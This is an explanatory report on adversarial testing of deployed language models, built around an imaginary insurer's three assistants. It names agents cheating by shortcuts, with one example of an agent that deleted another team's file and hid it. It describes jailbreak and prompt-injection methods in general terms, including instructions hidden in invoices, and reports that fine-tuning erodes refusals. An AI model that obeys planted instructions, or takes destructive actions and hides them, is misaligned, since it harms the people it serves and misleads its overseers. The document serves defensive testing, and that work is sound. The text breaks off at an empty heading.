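# Who should test deployed AI models for adversarial weaknesses, and what businesses should document

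## Who is a deployer, and what is adversarial testing?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, using patterns drawn from a very large body of writing. Most businesses that use one did not train it. They buy a product that contains a model, pay for access to a model running on another company's computers, or download a model and adjust it to their needs. Several organisations therefore shape the answer a customer receives, and each may assume that another has looked for the ways it could go wrong.

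### From the model developer to the people affected

The model developer is the organisation that trains the original model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes this work in stages. The developer gathers and filters text, then spends weeks or months processing it on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This "pre-training" produces a base model. In "post-training", the developer refines the base model, for example by rewarding answers that human raters like and penalising answers they dislike. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. The result is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model responds to any input.

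A business gets the model from a supplier, meaning whoever sells or licenses the model or a product built on it. The supplier may be the model's developer, a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon that hosts other firms' models, or a software company that has built a claims tool around a model it rents. Such intermediaries accumulate, and according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who has a stake in AI supply chains, they can make the chain much more complex.

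A model may pass through a modifier, an organisation that changes someone else's model, usually by training it further. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for a somewhat wider group, which it estimates to number in the thousands. Hugging Face, a public library of models, reportedly held over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of older ones.

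A deployer is an organisation that, under its own authority, uses an AI system in its work or offers it to customers or staff. A bank whose employees draft letters with a chatbot is a deployer, and so is a shop that puts one on its website. Deployers are distinct from users and from people who may never use the system themselves, such as a claimant whose file an insurance clerk has summarised with a chatbot. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has a separate category, "affected entities", for those who do not necessarily interact with the system.

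One firm can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for instance, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace the relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It describes a network with loops rather than a simple line from developer to user. The search started from 36 large model providers and its coverage is densest around them, so the map probably undercounts ordinary businesses at the far end of the supply chain.

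Names for the roles also vary. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act separates providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems and deployers. The British government wrote its code to contribute to a standard from the European body ETSI, which published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) last December.

No one in this network sees all of it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users know best what they want from a system but may not know about faults that organisations earlier in the network have already found. Williams and colleagues describe a similar gap, in which a modifier knows only part of how the model was developed and the developer cannot foresee every change that others will make. This matters for testing because a developer who has never seen an insurer's claim form will not think of an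 attack that depends on its layout.

### Model, system and the ways of adapting them

Much of the confusion about who has tested what comes from treating the model and the system as the same thing. The model is the trained network, while the system also includes instructions, data sources, tools, filters and an interface. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The same model can be used in both a homework helper and a payments process.

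A business can adapt what it has bought at either level.

| Way of adapting | What the business does | The model's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes a text, the "system prompt", that the software places ahead of every conversation | Unchanged |
| Retrieved documents | Connects a search of its own files, so that the software adds relevant passages to the prompt | Unchanged |
| Tools | Lets the model's output set off other software, such as a database lookup or a payment | Unchanged |
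| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data | Changed |
| Training from scratch | Collects the data and trains a new model | New |

A model whose parameters are unchanged is still an off-the-shelf model, however elaborate the system around it. Williams and colleagues count prompting and tools as modification too, because these can also make a model more capable or get round its safeguards. They have a point about risk, but fine-tuning a model and adding a payment tool call for different tests, because only fine-tuning changes the model that the developer tested.

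Cost explains why so few businesses train their own models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to research cited by Williams and colleagues.

A business can fine-tune either an open-weight model or a hosted one. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the business can fine-tune it on machines of its choosing and keep the result. The Partnership on AI points out in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that after such a release, the developer has no practical way to withdraw the systems that others build on the model. The parameters of a hosted model stay with the developer. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning a hosted model as joint production,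 in which the model provider contributes the model and the computing, and the business contributes its data and its knowledge of the field.

### An insurer with three assistants

Suppose that an insurer runs three assistants in its claims department.

- The bought assistant is a finished product from a software supplier. It summarises claim files for the staff who handle them. The supplier built it on a model that another company trained.
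- The fine-tuned assistant drafts a proposed decision on each claim. The insurer's data team downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on some years of past claims.
- The payment assistant talks to customers. It runs on a hosted model with unchanged parameters, which the insurer has linked to company files and to a tool that pays out small claims.

The insurer is imaginary but realistic. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), a survey of 347 insurers in 25 countries by the EU's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. When it announced the results, EIOPA (2026) noted that insurers rely heavily on outside providers. The law firm DLA Piper, summarising the survey, reports that insurers tend to buy standard products for general office productivity and to build their own applications,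 on third-party or open-source models, for the core processes where they hope to gain an edge. An insurer that does both will be responsible for more than one kind of assistant.

### What counts as adversarial testing

Adversarial testing, also commonly called red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model or system fail or do harm, so that someone can address the weakness before an attacker or customer encounters it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) traces the practice to software testing and cybersecurity red teaming. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weaknesses in an AI system. The testers often work with the system's developers, in a setting isolated from real use.

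A tester of the payment assistant might begin by asking directly for another customer's file. If the assistant refuses, the tester can put the request in Morse code or a language that was rare in the training data, or split it into several questions that each seem harmless. Bengio and colleagues list these methods among known "jailbreaks", meaning prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Many current models resist most of them, but people keep finding new ones. The tester might also hide a sentence in a repair invoice that tells the assistant to approve the claim. Software can do part of this work, usually with one model writing attacks on the system being tested and another judging from its responses whether they succeeded.

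A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks so that their results can be compared, while a red team can change its approach after each answer to look for the worst case in one particular system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses how this distinction has blurred. Automated tools now run large sets of attacks on many models and report a success rate. An insurer that receives such a rate from a supplier should ask whether anyone chose the attacks with its kind of system in mind.

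Penetration testing also involves attack, but the term ordinarily refers to attacks on a computer system, network or application. A penetration tester would try weak passwords and look for unpatched servers. The payment assistant could pass that test and still disclose a file to anyone who phrased the request cleverly enough. It could also refuse every such request and still be compromised through an ordinary security flaw. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University stresses that attackers can hack AI models like any other software, for instance by stealing the model itself, and argues that red teaming should cover these ordinary security concerns as well as weaknesses specific to AI. A business that connects a model to its files needs both kinds of testing, whether it buys them together or separately.

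An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. An auditor may check that somebody carried out adversarial tests and followed up the findings, without personally attempting any attacks.

In practice, these distinctions are less clear. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming. A supplier may call a model "red-teamed" after two months of work by specialists or after an afternoon with a list of known prompts, so the term alone is weak evidence of thorough testing.

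### Why some weakness remains

A residual vulnerability is a weakness that is known or likely to remain after testing and fixes. The definition includes likely weaknesses because a list of known faults is never complete. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks may not be low even when a red team reports none, since bugs often escape notice, especially when testers have little access or time.

Models are hard to defend partly because the possible inputs are so varied. Developers train models to withstand attacks, but this training requires specific examples of failure, so developers are always fixing known weaknesses while attackers look for new ones. One public exercise gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called modern systems "persistently vulnerable".

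A deeper reason is how language models process text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which an intruder types database commands into a web form field meant for something like a surname, and the database carries them out. Programmers can prevent this by passing the field's contents to the database strictly as data, so that they are never executed. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. The deployer's instructions, the customer's question and the text of an invoice all enter the model as one run of text, from which it predicts a continuation. An attacker who can get words into that text can therefore try to pass them off as instructions, which is called prompt injection. David C expects that there may never be a complete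 remedy like the one for SQL injection.

Marking outside text as data still lowers the odds of a successful attack, and limiting what the system can do lowers the damage. If ordinary software caps every payment at a fixed sum, the cap holds whatever the model produces. But the insurer cannot buy a filter that makes the payment assistant immune, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C advises businesses to assume that an attacker could gain direct use of any tool the model can reach, and to reconsider using a language model at all if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. So the same flaw in the same model costs the insurer little in an assistant that only writes summaries, but could cost it a lot in one that pays claims.

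### Who tested each assistant

For the assistant the insurer bought, the model developer has probably tested the model, and the supplier may have tested the product built on it. Neither had the insurer's claim files or knew how its staff work. The insurer can attack the finished product from the outside, as a user would, but it may not be able to see the instructions and filters inside.

The developer tested the original model, but the insurer now runs a fine-tuned version. That version exists only on the insurer's machines, so nobody has tested it unless the insurer did or hired someone to. The insurer is at least well placed to test it. Williams and colleagues note that an organisation holding a model's weights may be better equipped to find the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tuned a hosted model.

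The developer tested the exact model that the payment assistant runs on, but not with the insurer's files and payment tool, because only the insurer has combined them. A hidden instruction in an invoice can lead to a loss of money only in that combination, so the developer's tests can give false comfort.

If the insurer had trained its claims model in-house, it would be both developer and deployer, with no earlier tests to rely on. It would then be responsible for some tests that deployers seldom run. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns to the developer the tests that need direct access to the training data or the model, such as tests of dangerous capabilities and the limits of the model's knowledge.

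## What does the supplier's testing of an off-the-shelf model leave untested?

If the insurer asks whether anyone has tested the model inside the claims assistant it bought, the supplier will probably say, and is likely right, that the developer red-teamed it extensively. Before releasing a model, a large developer tests for harms that matter regardless of who uses it, such as help with chemical weapons or malicious code. Its testers check how reliably the model refuses such requests. They also measure its dangerous capabilities, meaning what it could help a criminal do if it did not refuse.

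The developer is the right organisation to do this testing because it requires rare specialists, some of whom handle knowledge that an insurer has no good reason to hold, and because the results are useful to every customer.

The developer lacks the insurer's claim files and has not read the system prompt that the supplier wrote for the claims assistant. It also does not know which databases the product can search, whether the user is a trained claims handler or a temp, or what the insurer legally owes its claimants.

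The way a business sets up a model can change how safely it behaves. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which connecting a model to a document search made it less safe, and others in which small changes to the system prompt weakened its safeguards. Goh and most of the team work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which builds chatbots for public use. The paper also points out that the usual safety benchmarks cover little of this. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, which is not how people talk to a chatbot. The HarmBench paper recognises that filters around a model matter, but the benchmark leaves them out, probably because there are so many ways to set them up.

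### Reading a developer's results for the bought assistant

Large developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Suppose the claims assistant runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that the model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct prompt injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. In a direct attack, the person typing tries to override the system's instructions, while in an indirect attack the instruction sits in something the system reads, such as an email or a web page. If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, about one direct attack in 10,000 and one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

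The direct score carries over fairly well, but the insurer has little use for it, because the people typing into this assistant are its own claims staff. (It would matter much more for the payment assistant, which talks to customers.)

The indirect score is more relevant, because claim files are full of documents that outsiders wrote, including repair invoices, doctors' letters and statements from the other driver. OpenAI's result shows that the model sometimes obeys an instruction hidden in such a document. The insurer's own rate may differ from one in 35, since the supplier's filters might lower it and a muddled system prompt might raise it. What counts as failure also depends on the product. If an assistant can send email, a tester might count a message sent to the attacker. If it writes summaries, the equivalent is a summary that leaves out the note suggesting fraud, and the clerk reading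 it would not notice the omission.

The success rate per attack can also understate the danger from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and about a 50% chance in 24. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent and the true figure could be higher.

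OpenAI's tests of whether the model helps with weapons or malicious code should apply almost completely to a claims assistant built on it, provided the supplier has not changed the model. The results are reassuring, but they have little to do with the ways the assistant is likely to go wrong.

Some weaknesses exist only in the finished product. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an attacker to extract data by indirect prompt injection without the user doing anything. Such a leak requires access to company data, which a model tested by itself does not have. The insurer also worries that a clerk in motor claims could use the assistant to read a colleague's medical file. That depends on how the supplier and the insurer set up access, so no test of GPT-6 Sol alone can show whether it is possible.

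System cards have other limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access an employee has, and METR will publish its assessments. This should make Anthropic's claims easier to trust. But METR studies the risk of building very powerful models, and it won't know any more about the insurer's files than Anthropic does.

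Comparing developers is also hard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra's concern is humanity losing control of AI, but a buyer with two system cards has a similar problem if each developer chose its own attacks and definition of success.

Even an outside tester's result depends on which attacks the tester chooses. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test commissioned by Anthropic in which no injection succeeded against its coding agent, and a researcher's later targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

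### What comes with an open-weight model

The supplier might instead have built the claims assistant on an open-weight model, as the insurer's own data team did for the assistant that drafts decisions. The main document is then usually a model card, a page that comes with the download and describes the model.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, in which the developer lists what people may not do with the model.

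The 75.2% figure is probably too high. It appears to come from a search for keywords taken from a NIST risk profile, and some of those keywords are very common words. For example, "capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, so a model card that mentions coding capabilities would be counted in both categories. These were the two most common categories, with 288 and 256 models.

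The team also tested whether more popular models had fuller documentation, again by counting keywords, and found no meaningful link, with downloads explaining less than 1% of the variation. All 500 models are popular, so the test did not compare them with obscure ones. Within the group, the developer's identity mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. An insurer should not assume that someone has documented a model's faults just because it is widely used.

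The cards' omissions matter more than the word counts. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". The sections frequently omit the test method, the failures found and the kind of attack that weakened the safeguards. From such a disclaimer, the insurer cannot repeat the test or judge whether it resembled the insurer's own use.

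Deployers also often lack information about a model's origins. Developers often train one model partly on another's output, or have another model grade its answers, but they rarely disclose this in a standard way. A deployer therefore cannot tell where the model's refusal behavior came from or whether it inherited another model's weaknesses.

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" to fill these gaps. On it, developers would state what the model is for, which other models influenced it, and how they trained it to behave safely. They would also report whether red teaming continued after release, who the red-teamers were, and how many took part.

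The most useful part of the card for a deployer is the record of observed behaviour. The developer fills in what happened when testers made a harmful request directly, paraphrased it, framed it as fiction, built up to it over several turns or used a known jailbreak. The developer also records the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or another model judged the answers. A later section covers known failures and anything nobody tested, with boxes to tick for tool use and behaviour across languages. The card ends with a warning that its results apply only to that release and that anyone who modifies the model should test it again.

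The card is still a proposal, and Chae and colleagues do not report a trial of it. They accept that developers have reason to present their models favourably, and suggest outside audits as a partial remedy. They designed the card for open-weight models and exclude hosted ones, where the developer keeps control, but most of its fields would also be sensible questions to ask about a hosted model.

### How far models differ on the same test

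Independent testing partly solves the comparison problem, because one tester can run the same attacks on every model. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests that covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test questions private so that they do not end up in training data.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch, gives the results for indirect prompt injection. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of whether a model working as an agent cheats by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people compete to break models.

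| What Gray Swan measured | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of 15 indirect injection attacks succeeds | 2.3% (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) | 94.3% (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |
| Share of runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Successful attacks per attempt, public contest of November 2026 | 0.3% (OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra) | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

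The first row shows a large difference between models, which matters for a product that reads outsiders' documents. Two suppliers could sell the insurer claims assistants that look alike, but a determined attacker could be about forty times as likely to succeed against the model in one as against the model in the other. Open-weight models did much worse on this test than closed ones. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. The filters that a developer runs around its own hosted models don't protect such a company.

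The cheating test involves 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. An insurer might worry that the payment assistant, told to clear a backlog, would similarly close claims that nobody has examined.

No model is best on every test, so a buyer has to decide which test most resembles the intended use. The two models that best resisted injection are both Gemini 4 models, but models in that family cheated in 8.0 to 19.5% of runs, much more often than the leading models. Small differences between models mean little because the estimates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8%.

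Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal notes, so some of the companies it ranks may be its customers. Even so, the tracker is better than system cards for comparing models. It can help the insurer reject a weak model, but it does not test the supplier's product.

### Testing the application as a whole

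Goh and colleagues describe how an organisation can do that itself. The organisation first lists risks, drawing on public catalogues of AI risks and the relevant law, then considers how each would arise in its own work. An aerospace parts manufacturer may care a great deal about wrong technical figures and little about hateful content, while the priorities are reversed for a companion chatbot. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff check the list, which should separate two risks only if they need different remedies. GovTech's list had three main groups: undesirable content, specialised advice (legal, financial or medical) and political content, which could undermine trust in a neutral public service.

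The next step is to write the attacks. Each prompt should target one risk and resemble what a real user might type. The set should range from blunt requests to elaborate ones and include local language. GovTech included prompts in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, because a model trained mostly on Western text might misinterpret them. The insurer would want to include the abbreviations its claims handlers use.

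The team then runs the prompts automatically against the whole application, including its instructions, document search and filters. It examines only the inputs and outputs, so this method suits a bought product if the supplier allows automated access.

A person or a program must then judge thousands of answers. Ready-made classifiers can spot hate speech or violence but miss breaches of an organisation's own rules. Goh and colleagues describe a refund chatbot that responds kindly and safely to a user who mentions self-harm, even though the company had decided that it should not discuss the subject at all. They therefore often count refusals as a stand-in for safety, and detect them with keyword searches, trained classifiers or another language model. They advise checking any of these methods against human judgements, because inaccurate judging makes the whole score unreliable.

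The score is the share of answers that were safe. Goh and colleagues offer no general pass mark, but they suggest treating the first result as a baseline, reading the failures by hand and deciding which ones the organisation can tolerate. A poor score doesn't have to rule out deployment if other measures, such as making users log in, keep most attackers away. The score also doesn't measure usefulness, so an assistant that refused every request would do very well.

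GovTech tried this on two public-facing chatbots before their release. It wrote 1,600 basic prompts and combined them with known attack templates to make 33,600 harder ones. Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to address them, and that the people responsible for the chatbots became more confident. Because Goh and colleagues publish no scores and had no comparison group, the pilot shows that an organisation can carry out the method, but not how many faults it catches.

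The framework is also narrower than the insurer needs. It covers simple or common attacks by a reasonably knowledgeable user. The pilot judged written answers and left conversations over several turns to future work. The insurer could learn something useful from such a test about the claims assistant's answers to staff. But to find out how the payment assistant handles a forged invoice, the insurer would have to plant instructions in test documents and watch what the payment tool does.

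Goh and colleagues warn that their own work, by helping those who build applications to test them, may shift the burden of evaluation away from the developers of leading models. They intend it to complement the developers' tests, not replace them. The concern is reasonable because if every deployer tests for itself, a developer can more easily treat a weakness in the model as the customer's problem. A customer with a hosted model can work around such a weakness but cannot retrain the model to remove it.

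### Questions for the supplier

The insurer should ask its questions before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale. EU law requires some suppliers to provide part of this information anyway. Many of the questions below are adapted from fields in the safety card that Chae and colleagues propose, and the rest are based on the gaps described above.

1. **Which model does the product run on, in which version, and has anyone modified it?** The supplier should also promise notice before it switches. Gray Swan already lists a GPT-6.2 Sol, dated 17 November, so OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol may not describe what a customer is using by December.
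2. **Which tests did you run on the finished product, and which results come from the model developer?** The supplier should be able to say whether its own instructions, filters and document search were switched on.
3. **Who attacked it, when, and for how long?** The label "red-teamed" does not answer any of this.
4. **What attacks did they use, and what counted as a success?** For this product, some should have involved instructions hidden in invoices and letters. The insurer should also ask whether the success rate is for a single attempt or for a series.
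5. **Who judged the results?** If another model did, the supplier should know how often it agreed with people.
6. **What got through, and what did you do about it?** The insurer needs to hear about faults that remain as well as those the supplier fixed, and whether anyone repeated the attack after each fix.
7. **What have you not tested?** Scanned documents, long conversations and languages other than English are likely gaps. A supplier that cannot name any has probably not looked.
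8. **May we attack the product ourselves, and whom do we tell if we find something?** The insurer will need written permission, a test copy without real claimants' data, and a named contact.

A supplier may reasonably decline to put every answer in writing, since a detailed list of unfixed faults would help an attacker. It could instead let the insurer's security staff read the full results under a confidentiality agreement, or have the outside testers brief them. If it can offer only the model developer's system card, the insurer should assume that nobody has tested the product and plan to test it before using it on real claims.

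## Does fine-tuning undo the safety testing already done?

The assistant the insurer fine-tuned on past claims no longer runs on the model the developer tested. The new model may still behave much like the original, but fine-tuned models quite often lose some of their safe behaviour (a safety regression), even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to this risk in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), both models then gave more harmful responses on average. These models are now obsolete, but later work has found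 the same effect in many newer models, with a good number of exceptions.

### Refusals before and after harmless training

Cisco compared Llama-2-7B with three versions that Microsoft researchers had fine-tuned for biomedicine, finance and law. It gave each model 250 jailbreak prompts and scored the harmfulness of every answer from 0 to 4. The original scored above 1 on 1.6% of its answers and the fine-tuned versions on 26.4 to 27.6%, a roughly 17-fold increase. Cisco reports that a harmful response became over 22 times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities. Cisco has a commercial interest in this result because it sells AI testing, and it tested variants of only one old model.

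Fraser and colleagues repeated the Alpaca and Dolly experiment on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, two small models popular with developers because they run on ordinary hardware. They trained each model five times on each collection, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They saved a copy after each of five passes through the data and gave every copy 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests that the model fulfilled.

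A much larger comparison shows that the kind of fine-tuning data matters. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points, the study's threshold for counting refusals as weakened. The table covers seven of the eight models, each trained three times on each dataset with LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters frozen.

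| Harmless training data | Versions with weakened refusals | Change in compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | Median rise of 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | Median rise of 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | Median rise of 15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3 of 21 | A few points, except in one model |
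| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points |

The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Cao and colleagues also retrained all the parameters of two models on the three instruction datasets. The retrained models complied with 41 to 84% of harmful requests, compared with 0.7% and 3.1% for the originals.

Each LoRA run used only 1,600 examples, which took very little computing compared with the original training. The compute threshold that EU guidelines apply to those who modify models is therefore a poor guide to whether a modified model still refuses what it refused before.

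Researchers disagree about how safe it is for a business to train a model for one narrow task, and other studies are less reassuring than the last two rows. *DataRx* (2026) reports that task-specific training can degrade safety too. It suggests that earlier studies missed this because they used models that were safer to begin with and changed the parameters cautiously. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that training on mathematics problems made both Llama-2-7B and a Mistral model easier to attack.

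In the experiment closest to the insurer's case, *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* trained open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. The results are among the more worrying, with strong refusals on SORRY-Bench falling from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal data, as claim files do unless someone removes it.

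Safety lost early in fine-tuning can return with further training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, for five passes each. Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models gave about as many harmful answers as they had before fine-tuning, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave fewer. Only the smallest model gave more harmful answers on average.

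Larger models may hold up somewhat better, but they aren't immune. In Cao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 models, fine-tuning on the instruction data raised compliance to between 23 and 34% in the 8-billion-parameter version and between 13 and 22% in the 32-billion-parameter version. Both are still much smaller than the largest models, and none of the studies in this section fine-tuned the leading closed models of late 2026.

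### Models that someone else has fine-tuned

The insurer could also have downloaded a model that a stranger had already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited such models from Hugging Face. It compared fine-tuned versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the originals on 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability.

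The Llama versions scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety than the original on a 100-point scale. That average includes the raw Llama model from before its developer trained it to follow instructions, which is not a fine-tuned product. Without it, the average drop is about 3.1 points. One version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original, so either the original rarely refused or the score measures only part of what changed.

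The Qwen versions scored on average 0.7 points higher on safety than the original model, but they refused far more harmless requests, which lowered their score for avoiding needless refusals by 20.1 points. One version, trained to call other software, scored 18.5 points higher on safety and 29.7 points lower on avoiding needless refusals. A buyer who looked only at the safety score would think that version was an improvement. General ability fell by more than nine points on average in both families. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, so their sample may not represent all the models on Hugging Face.

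*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results across 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Models often improved on one safety measure and got worse on another, and results differed substantially between measures. The paper concludes that testing the original model cannot replace testing the adapted one.

Specialist training can make a model less safe even within its speciality. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version trained on medical text. The medical version did worse on every safety-relevant measure, including how it handled contradictions and whether it treated demographic groups alike. Its accuracy on ordinary test cases did not reveal these problems. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for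 Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with the original models they were trained from. One family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer, three were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on its size. Specialist training evidently doesn't have to reduce safety, but a buyer can't assume that a particular specialist model is as safe as its original.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

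The simplest explanation is forgetting. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to fit new examples, and if none of these calls for a refusal, nothing in the training reinforces refusing. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the problem this way and uses remedies from research on "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones.

An experiment by Fraser and colleagues offers some evidence that how harmful a model becomes after fine-tuning depends on how far the new answers differ from what it would have written anyway. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. It became much less harmful than the versions trained on the original answers, so the mechanics of training cannot be the main cause of the harm.

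Forgetting could mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it still does but refuses less. A refusal rate does not show which has happened, so Cao and colleagues examined the models' internal numbers. For each original model, they fitted a "probe", a simple statistical test that uses these numbers to estimate whether a request is harmful. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version.

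The probe separated harmful from harmless requests at the end of the user's request about as well as it had in the original in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The change appeared at the last piece of text before the answer, where the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. Versions that complied more kept less of the separation.

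This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning erases the distinction. It is weaker evidence about what causes the compliance, because a probe can find information in the internal numbers that the model doesn't use. Still, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion mathematically in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They argue that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway that turns the internal signal of harm into a refusal, and that as few as 100 harmless examples can do this.

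*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a different account, arguing that harmless training may at first miss the few directions of parameter change, among many, that affect safety, but that the curvature of the problem then bends its path towards them. The paper derives a law in which the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training multiplies the loss by sixteen. This is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' results. In the runs they tracked that ended with weakened refusals, about two-fifths of the eventual rise in compliance had occurred by the time an eighth of the training was done. The two results don't contradict each other outright, though, because the law describes a mathematical measure of safety rather than a compliance rate.

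If a fine-tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, a business should be able to restore its refusals with much less work than repeating the developer's safety training. Guo and colleagues report that a few safety examples can be enough. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tried something similar on a small multilingual model, mixing 47 of the original model's own refusals, copied five times, into the harmless training data. This removed more of the damage than a more elaborate method that adjusts the training steps, but the model then refused more harmless requests.

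### Emergent misalignment

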